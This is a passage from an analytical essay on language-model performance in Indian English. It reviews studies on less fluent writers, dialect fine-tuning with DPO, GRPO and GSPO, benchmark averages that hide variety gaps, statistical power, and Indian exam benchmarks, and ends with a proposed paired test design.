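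Researchers have also studied whether people who write less fluent English get worse help. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) started with about 174,000 writing requests in Chinese and English that people had sent to chatbots. They had a model translate the Chinese requests into English at set levels of skill, from 1 to 4, on five scales: content, organization, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 variants. One of the weakest begins, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The researchers gave the same 5,000 variants to 34 open-weight models and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5.

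The models did not copy misspellings or grammatical errors into their replies. However, in a test on three models, requests with thinner content, looser organization or poorer vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses and lower overall quality. Each extra point on the skill scale went with a quality score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher.

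Zhou and colleagues estimated these effects for four of the scales, leaving out organization because it overlapped too much with the rest. Since the smallest effect is 0.04 and the largest 0.14, the four must add up to between 0.26 and 0.46. If the effects simply add, a writer at level 1 on all four would get a reply worse by

3 × 0.26 ≈ 0.8 to 3 × 0.46 ≈ 1.4 points

than a writer at level 4. That is a big difference on a five-point scale.

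Part of the difference in scores may have little to do with language. The instructions for level 1 on content called for vague or insufficient ideas, so some variants probably omit details from the original request. The grader judged each reply against a full translation of the request, so a model would lose points for ignoring details it never received. People who compared 100 translations with the originals rated the preservation of meaning at 4.13 out of 5 on average, which is good but leaves room for such losses.

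FABLE is a poor stand-in for Indian English. Its scales treat every departure from standard English as a lack of skill, so "We are knowing each other" would lower the score for language use, and *revert* in the sense of *reply* would count as a wrong word. This is a mistake because Sharma found that some features of Indian English persist among fluent speakers. An Indian lawyer may use *only* for emphasis in a request that is detailed, well organized and rich in vocabulary, and no level in FABLE describes that combination. FABLE's translations also come from Chinese, and a model produced them by imitating weak writers.

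Some of the findings may still carry over. Grammar seems to matter little. When the researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meaning, better language use was associated with slightly worse replies, while better content, vocabulary and mechanics were associated with better ones. This is consistent with the rewritten benchmarks, where most grammatical features of Indian English caused only small losses. Many Indians are also still learning English, including some whom the census counts as speakers. A shopkeeper in Kanpur who writes a short, vague request because writing in English is difficult may well receive a shorter and vaguer letter than the lawyer, and FABLE is a reasonable guide for such users.

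### Training models to write Indian English

*DiaLLM* reports the most direct attempt to change the replies. The researchers trained three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B) to write Indian, Australian or Northern British English, in three stages:

1. *More reading.* Each model trained on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties. About 1.6 million tokens came from ICE-India.
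2. *Example answers.* The researchers took good answers to ordinary questions, used Multi-VALUE to add the grammar of the target variety, and trained the model to produce them.
3. *Alignment.* The model then learned to prefer answers in the variety. The researchers compared three methods, known as DPO, GRPO and GSPO.

DPO learns from fixed pairs, here an answer in the variety and the same answer in standard English. GRPO and GSPO have the model write four answers to each question, then score the answers and reinforce the better ones. The two differ mainly in whether they assign credit word by word or to the whole answer.

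The score comes largely from software that estimates the probability that each feature is present. For Indian English there are 38 features from eWAVE, and

feature score = ln(1 + *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₃₈)

Because of the logarithm, each additional feature adds less to the score than the one before. In the reward, this score has a weight of 0.8, and two measures of whether the answer kept the meaning of the example answer have weights of 0.1 each. All three are put on a common scale before they are weighted.

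Alignment, the second stage, barely changed the benchmark scores of the Indian English versions of the models. None of the scores on five tests, including BESSTIE's sentiment and sarcasm tasks, changed by more than about 2.5 points. Without a target variety, the effects were less consistent. Llama's score on a reasoning test fell from 46 to 31 under GRPO, while Qwen's rose from 54 to 74 under DPO. The tests measure how well a model reads, so they were unlikely to detect the change that mattered, which was in the models' replies.

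The writing changed, mostly at the second stage. After training, 38 percent of the Indian English replies contained at least one clear marker of the variety, up from almost none. One reply began, "I am understanding that being late can be frustrating". Two Indian annotators compared Llama's replies before and after this training. When they had a preference, they judged the trained model's reply more Indian 84 percent of the time.

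GRPO, the method that raised the feature score most, did slightly better than the others on the sentiment test but was not the best on the other two measures of the writing. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Measure | After stage 2 | DPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in Indian texts | 81.5 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| Feature score (average of three varieties) | 1.54 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
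| Clear markers per 1,000 tokens (average of three varieties) | 1.51 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Indian replies that a classifier recognized as Indian | 48% | 64% | 48% | 40% |

The formula may be one reason. A score of 1.60 corresponds to probabilities that add up to about 4. Four unmistakable features would produce that total, but so would a probability of about 0.1 for each of the 38 features. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing sentences in which the software assigns a small probability to many features, even if they contain nothing an Indian reader would notice. The software was also trained on sentences that Multi-VALUE rewrote, so it detects that tool's version of Indian English, which overuses some features.

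The researchers' more general explanation is that eWAVE records which features occur in a variety, not which ones make a text sound Indian. Many of these features also occur in other varieties. The reward also doesn't appear to cover vocabulary, so using *prepone* or *do the needful* would probably not raise it. When the annotators preferred either the stage 2 reply or the GRPO reply, they tended to choose the one with more contractions, which suggests that they were looking for natural speech.

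The human judgments are weak evidence for ranking the methods. When the two annotators picked the most Indian of three replies, they chose DPO's half the time but agreed on only 3 of 25 questions, fewer than expected by chance. When they compared GRPO with the stage 2 model directly, 28 of 50 judgments were ties. The classifier results rest on 25 replies each, so Llama's 64 and 48 percent are 16 and 12 replies. Qwen's results are further apart, at 19 replies for DPO and 9 for GRPO. It is safer to conclude that optimizing harder for the reward brought no visible benefit than that DPO is the better method.

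### Should a model reply in Indian English?

People in conversation tend to move toward each other's way of speaking, and a model that never does so may seem distant. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) makes the stronger argument that models treat other varieties as deviant and so reassert a single idealized standard. This argument is most persuasive when a user asks for help with their own writing. In the dialogue that Ugwuanyi and colleagues published, Iker Erdocia cites research in which ChatGPT's suggestions tended to turn Indian English into American English. A user who wanted only typing errors fixed would lose some of their wording, possibly without noticing.

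However, many users come to a chatbot for standard English. The students LaDousa and Davis interviewed thought their job prospects depended on it, and Quirk's worry about learners who never acquire the standard applies to a chatbot as much as to a teacher. Matching the user's English also requires the model to guess which variety they use. Human annotators often misjudged where the BESSTIE texts came from, and a model that answered an American with an Indian surname in Indian English would cause offense. The reader may also be someone other than the user. A letter to a university in Ohio should suit the admissions office, whichever English the applicant used to ask for it.

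The most serious practical objection to replying in the user's variety is that the model may caricature it. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of replies that always favored the user's variety, and its Singapore English replies contained 2.6 times as many of the trained features as the user's own writing. It also added dialect to replies for people who wrote standard English. Adding pairs that penalized excess dialect reduced the ratio to 0.8 and nearly eliminated dialect in replies to standard English, but the model still failed three of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. The method had little effect on Qwen3 8B.

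Overusing a variety's features is only one way for a model to caricature it. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models underused the grammar of African-American Vernacular English, kept stereotyped associations about its speakers, and wrote in a more positive tone than human writers did. Correcting the grammar would not fix the stereotypes or the tone.

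A model that answers in the variety only on request doesn't have to guess. *DiaLLM* argues for offering this option, and Kou and colleagues leave the decision to speakers, citing research in which Black Americans wanted a choice. Esther Airemionkhale, another participant in the dialogue, notes that Grammarly already lists Indian English among its settings. The option is less useful if the model imitates the variety badly. One Singaporean who rated ChatGPT's attempts called the exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy", though a Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT almost answered like "people like me".

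Much of the disagreement comes from treating Indian English as all or nothing. Edited Indian prose has standard grammar, mostly British spelling and amounts in *lakh* and *crore*. When a user has written *colour* and "₹12 lakh", a model can reply in this style without risk of caricature, and it seems a better default than American English. Reproducing constructions such as "I am understanding" is riskier, so a model should do it only when asked. When a model edits a user's text, it should leave Indian wording alone unless the intended reader would misunderstand it.

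Which variety of English Indian users would choose for a model's replies is still an open question. Researchers could show them the same reply in American English, edited Indian English and informal Indian English, and ask which they prefer for a chat, an office email and help with an exam. Their preferences may well differ across these uses.

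## How large a gap a standard score can hide

A model can do worse in Indian English without its published score moving, because the score is an average over questions that contain little or no Indian English. Call *w* the share of a benchmark's items that are in Indian English, *A* the model's accuracy on the SAE items and *g* the variety gap. Then

overall score = (1 − *w*) × *A* + *w* × (*A* − *g*) = *A* − *w* × *g*

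If none of the items are in Indian English (*w* = 0), the score is *A* however large the gap. If a tenth of the items are in Indian English and the gap is 5 points, the score is half a point below *A*.

Half a point is less than chance alone produces. A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent will not score exactly 90 on every set of 1,000 questions. The standard error, the typical size of the chance deviation, is

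100 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.95 points

and 95 times in 100 the score will land within 1.86 points of the truth. Dividing that margin by *w* gives the gap at which the fall would start to exceed it:

| Share of items in Indian English | Fall caused by a 5-point gap | Gap that would lower the score by 1.86 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | No gap is large enough |
| 1% | 0.05 | No gap is large enough |
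| 10% | 0.5 | 19 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.7 |

A bigger benchmark shrinks the margin of error, but even with a million items, no one can tell from a score of 89.5 that it would have been 90 without the gap. To measure the gap, the developer has to score the Indian English items separately. A 1,000-item test with *w* at 10 percent has only 100 of them, so a score of 85 on those items is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

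### One feature and two users

The same formula works for a single feature. Suppose 2 percent of a user's questions contain an amount above one lakh, and writing it in lakh or crore lowers the model's accuracy on those questions by 20 points. The overall loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points, or four more wrong answers in 1,000 questions.

If such amounts appear in 60 percent of an accountant's questions, the loss is 12 points. At fifty questions a day, that is six extra wrong answers, some of them off by a factor of 10 or 100.

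Only amounts of 100,000 or more can test the Indian number system, and these are uncommon in GSM8K, whose problems are mostly about things like pocket money and bakery sales. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and sells at a profit. Every number in the question is below one lakh, although the intermediate steps include 130,000 and 200,000. Even the problems with larger amounts write them in American notation, so *w* is effectively zero for *lakh* and *crore*.

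Tests with far larger sums have the same limitation. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5.1. Its office tasks include OfficeQA, in which a model has to find tables in old US Treasury Bulletins and calculate from them. Fable 5.1 scored 80.2 percent. The bulletins contain many large amounts, but a model that couldn't interpret "crore" could score just as well.

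Anyone can check another benchmark by searching its questions for *lakh*, *crore* and commas in the Indian pattern. If a random sample of 300 questions contains none of these, then very probably fewer than 1 percent of the questions in the whole set contain any.

### Near the ceiling

A drop in percentage points becomes a poor measure of harm as scores approach 100. A model that falls from 98 to 96 percent loses 2 points, but its error rate doubles from 2 to 4 percent.

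| Accuracy in SAE | Accuracy in Indian English | Errors per 1,000 questions | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 400 → 420 | 5% |
| 90% | 88% | 100 → 120 | 20% |
| 94% | 92% | 60 → 80 | 33% |
| 98% | 96% | 20 → 40 | 100% |

Mistakes in the answer key make the last row worse than it looks. If the key is wrong on 1.5 percent of the items, a model that never errs scores only 98.5. The model at 98 then has 5 real errors per 1,000 items and the one at 96 has 25, so a 2-point gap means five times as many real errors.

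Many well-known tests are now in this range. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes the multilingual version of MMLU as saturated, with the top models clustered at high scores.

Easy questions also hide misreadings. A model that misreads *revert*, which here means *reply*, will still answer Paris to the invented request "Kindly revert with the capital of France". If most of a test's questions are like this, the model can misread many words and still get a perfect score, then go wrong on "Kindly revert the draft with your comments", where the task depends on what the word means. A small gap on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on harder work.

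### How many questions a test needs

A test that sets out to find the gap has to be large enough. The usual standard is 80 percent power, which means that if the gap is real, the test will find a statistically significant difference four times out of five. For a paired test, call *d* the share of items on which the model is right in one variety and wrong in the other. With *g* and *d* written as fractions,

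items needed = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

The 7.85 comes from the two standards of proof, 5 percent for false alarms and 80 percent for power: (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 7.85.

Suppose that a model scores 90 percent in SAE and 87 in Indian English, and that 8 percent of its answers differ. It gets 5.5 percent of the items right only in SAE and 2.5 percent right only in Indian English. The test then needs 7.85 × (0.08 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 690 items. An unpaired test, with different questions for each variety, needs

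items per variety = 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

or about 3,540 in all. The same formulas give the sizes for other gaps, again starting from 90 percent and with 8 percent of paired answers differing:

| Gap in points | Paired items | Unpaired items per variety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,270 | 14,750 |
| 2 | 1,560 | 3,840 |
| 3 | 690 | 1,770 |
| 5 | 240 | 680 |

Pairing helps more when *d* is smaller. When MMLU questions were rewritten in Indian English, GPT-4o mini went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on about 10.5 percent of them. With *d* at that level, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 910 items. If the answers to the two versions were unrelated, *d* would be about 20 percent and the paired test would need 1,770 items, the same number the unpaired test needs for each variety.

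Several of the model-rewritten benchmarks had roughly 400 paired items left. A test of that size can reliably detect a gap of about 4 points but not one of 2 or 3, so a result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a gap that would raise a strong model's errors by a third.

Detecting a large effect of a single feature takes far fewer items, if the tester looks for it. If writing an amount in lakh changes 22 percent of answers from right to wrong and 2 percent from wrong to right, about 40 paired items are enough to show the 20-point loss. But if only 2 percent of users' questions contain such amounts, a random sample would need 2,000 questions to yield those 40. Collecting the rare items deliberately and correcting for their rarity afterwards takes much less work.

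### Which varieties the published tests cover

Joshi and colleagues found that the standard English benchmarks consist mostly of SAE, so *w* is close to zero for the scores that developers usually advertise. Recent multilingual results barely change this. In the multilingual section of the Fable 5.1 system card, the model averaged 94.0 percent on Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, and 93.0 percent on *MILU*, which Verma, Khan and colleagues (2024) compiled from Indian exam papers in ten Indian languages and English.

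Neither average would reveal a problem with English. *MILU*'s published averages weight its 11 languages equally, so a 5-point fall in English would lower the average by 0.45 points. A 10-point fall would take Fable 5.1 from 93.0 to 92.1, the same score as Claude Opus 5, so the two models would look equally good. In Global MMLU, a 5-point fall in one of the 42 languages lowers the average by 0.12 points. Its English part is the original MMLU, so a model's weakness in Indian English could not lower the score.

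The dialect suites vary widely in what they cover, and few of the available scores concern India. *DiaLLM* cites work that documents dialect gaps across 281 varieties, but only two of the five rows in its table for models adapted to Indian English involve Indian texts, both from BESSTIE. The other three are GLUE, a set of language tasks in standard English; VALUE, which is GLUE rewritten in African American English; and the identification task with no Indian class, which the researchers treat as a measure of general sensitivity to dialect.

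| Suite | English it contains | Scores for Indian English |
|---|---|---|
| DIALECTBENCH, identification task | British, American, generic | None |
| VALUE | African American | None |
| Trans-EnV | 18 regional dialects, 10 learner groups | None |
| BESSTIE | Australian, British, Indian | Sentiment, sarcasm |
| *Far Out* | Australian, Indian | Slang |
| EnDive | Indian and four other varieties | Twelve rewritten benchmarks |
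| Multi-VALUE | 50 varieties, including Indian | Reading, database queries |

The capabilities chapter of the Fable 5.1 card lists none of these seven suites.

Indian projects have mostly concentrated on languages other than English, because models do worse in them. In *IndicDBBench*, Dawar, Karanth and colleagues (2026) had four models turn questions about Indian government data into database queries. The models averaged 64.6 percent in English and about 9 points less in the Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) versions. The English baseline includes only one variety of English.

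NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, released a broader suite in October 2026, described in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). It covers chat, reasoning, code and several other abilities, and combines existing Indian benchmarks with translations of English ones. The pretraining data released with it covers the 22 languages in the Eighth Schedule of the Indian constitution, which do not include English. Indian English thus has no clear place in either English or Indian benchmarks, because makers of English tests count it as English and makers of Indian tests count it as the language they translate from.

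AI4Bharat and the company Josh Talks AI also launched an evaluation platform in August 2026. It covers accents, dialects, document processing and legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). A score for written Indian English would fit there.

### Indian exams as tests of English

Three Indian benchmarks include English questions written by Indians, so they seem at first to supply what the standard tests lack. Two of them have more than 10,000 English questions each.

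*MILU* has 14,036 English questions out of about 85,000. Verma and colleagues gathered them from websites that publish past papers of more than 1,500 competitive exams, such as those for the civil service. The researchers included English because these questions often concern Indian culture, which existing benchmarks cover poorly. GPT-4o scored 80.66 percent on the English questions, its best result in any of the eleven languages; its average across them was 72.73 percent.

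The questions are in the English of Indian examiners, which is formal and mostly standard. The paper includes five sample questions beside five from MMLU. One refers to a decision "taken by Maharashtra government", without *the*. Another reads "FASTag at the Toll Gates uses which waves?", where an American editor would move "which waves" to the front. A third, about a man who earns Rs. 12,000 a month and saves Rs. 1200, involves only amounts far below one lakh. Five questions are too few to estimate feature density, but they suggest that exam English has some of the grammar in the eWAVE list and may have little of the vocabulary that causes misreadings.

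A low score on such questions is weak evidence about a model's English, because they also require knowledge of India. A model that lacks the fact that FASTag is India's electronic toll system may miss a question about it however well it handles the word order. GPT-4o mini scored 69.4 percent on *MILU*'s English questions and about 71.5 percent on the MMLU questions used in the rewriting experiment. No one can tell how much of that 2-point difference comes from the examiners' English, because the Indian questions might be harder in content and easier in wording, or the reverse.

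The confusion is plainer in a second benchmark, *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025), which has 52,494 questions in English and 21,672 in Hindi from exams in law, finance, agriculture and Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine. GPT-4o scored 76.49 percent in law and 59.74 percent in Ayurveda, a difference of nearly 17 points between two sets of Indian exam papers. The most likely cause is that GPT-4o has less knowledge of Ayurveda than of law. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since Ayurveda has the largest share of questions rated easy (53 percent). Differences this large would hide a gap of 3 or 4 points between varieties of English.

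Some of the errors may also come from how the questions were prepared. Devane and colleagues used software to read scanned exam papers and a language model to extract the questions and match them with the answer keys. Experts then checked the results, but a single misread digit can make a math problem wrong. The finance section may still be the best source of Indian number words. It has 5,686 questions on problem solving and 4,845 on mathematics for finance, across both languages. Picking out the English ones that contain *lakh* or *crore* would take an afternoon.

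IndQA is the newest of the three, and its questions are closer to what people ask a chatbot. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, who wrote 2,278 questions in twelve languages, including English and Hinglish, on subjects such as food and law. The experts also wrote the criteria another model uses to grade the answers. If the questions are split evenly among the languages, about 190 are in English, too few to detect a 3-point gap. The questions also differ between languages, and OpenAI warns that IndQA "is not a language leaderboard".

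Its other problem for measuring a variety gap is that OpenAI tried each question on its strongest models, mainly GPT-4o, o3 and GPT-4.5, and kept those that most of the models failed to answer acceptably. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it can create a false gap. For example, GPT-4o mini missed about 3,600 MMLU questions in Indian English, about 760 of which it had answered correctly in SAE. Keeping only those 3,600 questions would give a gap of 21 points, compared with 2.7 on the full set. Keeping only the questions it missed in SAE would instead make the model appear 14 points better in Indian English.

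All three benchmarks would become useful paired tests if someone rewrote their English questions in Standard American English. With 14,036 pairs, *MILU* could detect a gap of about 0.7 points in exam English if 8 percent of answers differed between versions. IndQA would also need to be limited to models that were not used to choose its questions.

### The case that little is hidden

A skeptic can argue that the gap has mostly closed. *DiaLLM* opens with an Indian customer writing about a late parcel, "kindly do the needful and prepone the delivery", and assumes that a modern model will understand. The credible measurements of the gap in 2024 models ranged from 0 to about 5 points, and models have improved a great deal since.

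The *MILU* result supports the skeptic more than its makers intended. A high score in SAE puts no limit on the gap, but a high score in Indian English does, because accuracy in SAE cannot exceed 100:

variety gap ≤ 100 − accuracy in Indian English

Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0 percent across *MILU*'s eleven languages. Its English score is probably at least that high, since English was the best language for GPT-4o and for the other commercial models in the original tests. If so, the examiners' English, gaps in the model's knowledge and errors in the key together cost it at most 7 points, and the share due to English is presumably small. (Arithmetic alone does not guarantee this. Ten perfect scores and a 23 in English would also average 93.)

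Model size seems to help as well. In *DialectLLM*, larger models also wrote better in a requested variety of English. The difference may be greater than the scores indicate, because small models sometimes gave incoherent replies, which the judges skipped instead of marking down. But this is only indirect support, because writing in a variety is a different skill from understanding it.

Users in India may also adapt their wording to the software, as many South Asian speakers in the United States said they do. If so, a test of ordinary messages would overestimate the gap they experience.

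The skeptic is probably right about edited Indian prose, but the argument is weaker elsewhere. Users can avoid only the words they know cause problems, and someone who has used *doubt* to mean *question* since childhood has no reason to suspect it. They also cannot rewrite what other people wrote. An accountant who uploads a client's ledger in lakh leaves the numbers as they are, and Reddy and colleagues found lower accuracy when only the commas in a sum changed. Users must also do all the work of adapting, and no score measures that effort.

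Even a small gap would matter at India's scale. If thirty million people each asked a model one question a day in Indian English, a gap of 1 percentage point in accuracy would produce 300,000 more wrong answers daily.

### A test that would show the gap

The test material should be real messages and documents, used with their writers' consent. Three kinds of text would cover most uses: edited prose such as news reports and court filings, office email, and informal chat. A fourth group would be questions whose answers depend on the value of an amount in lakh or crore. Each writer should give their first language and schooling, so the tester can see whether the gap mainly affects certain groups of writers.

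Every item needs a question whose one correct answer depends on the meaning of the text. For the train message with the misleading *only*, "Can a passenger buy a ticket before boarding?" is a good question and "What is the message about?" is a poor one.

Each text should appear in three versions:

1. the original
2. the original with typing errors and vagueness removed, but with its Indian English intact
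3. a version in SAE with the same content

The middle version is needed because anyone who rewrites a hasty message in SAE will also tidy it. Without it, an improvement that came from clearer writing would look like an effect of SAE. The difference between the first two versions is the effect of haste, and the difference between the last two is the variety gap.

Dawar and colleagues offer a sound way to check rewritten questions. Two native speakers independently judged whether each translation meant the same as the original, a third settled disagreements, and the team discarded translations that failed. The correct database query stayed the same, so the answer key did too. They also used software to rate the translations, and found that the gap between English and the Indian languages was 12.2 points on the best third and 11.1 on the worst. If bad translations had caused the gap, it should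 have been larger on the worst third. The same comparison would have helped show whether rewriting damaged the pronoun tests.

Indian readers should then answer the questions from the Indian English text alone, and the tester should drop any item on which fewer than four in five choose the answer marked correct. This removes unanswerable items without using a model, so it cannot create a false gap the way filtering by models' mistakes does. The questions are too easy if, in a pilot, models outside the main test score near 100 on the SAE versions.

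The calculation above gives about 690 items for each kind of text. It assumes that the items are independent, but messages from one writer share that writer's habits. If each writer contributes ten messages and the model's results on them have a modest correlation of 0.05, the test needs 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many items, or about 1,000. Three kinds of text at 1,000 each, plus 100 questions about amounts, make 3,100 items. With three versions of each, the model would give 9,300 answers, compared with 14,042 for MMLU. Most of the expense would be paying people to write and check the items.

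The tester should publish a separate gap for each of the four groups, along with the numbers of answers lost and gained. Users can then weight the gaps by what they actually do. With invented gaps, the sum for two users might look like this:

| Kind of question | Gap | Student's share | Accountant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prose | 0.5 | 38% | 20% |
| Office email | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Informal chat | 4 | 40% | 0% |
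| Amounts in lakh or crore | 20 | 2% | 60% |
| Expected loss | | 2.6 points | 12.5 points |
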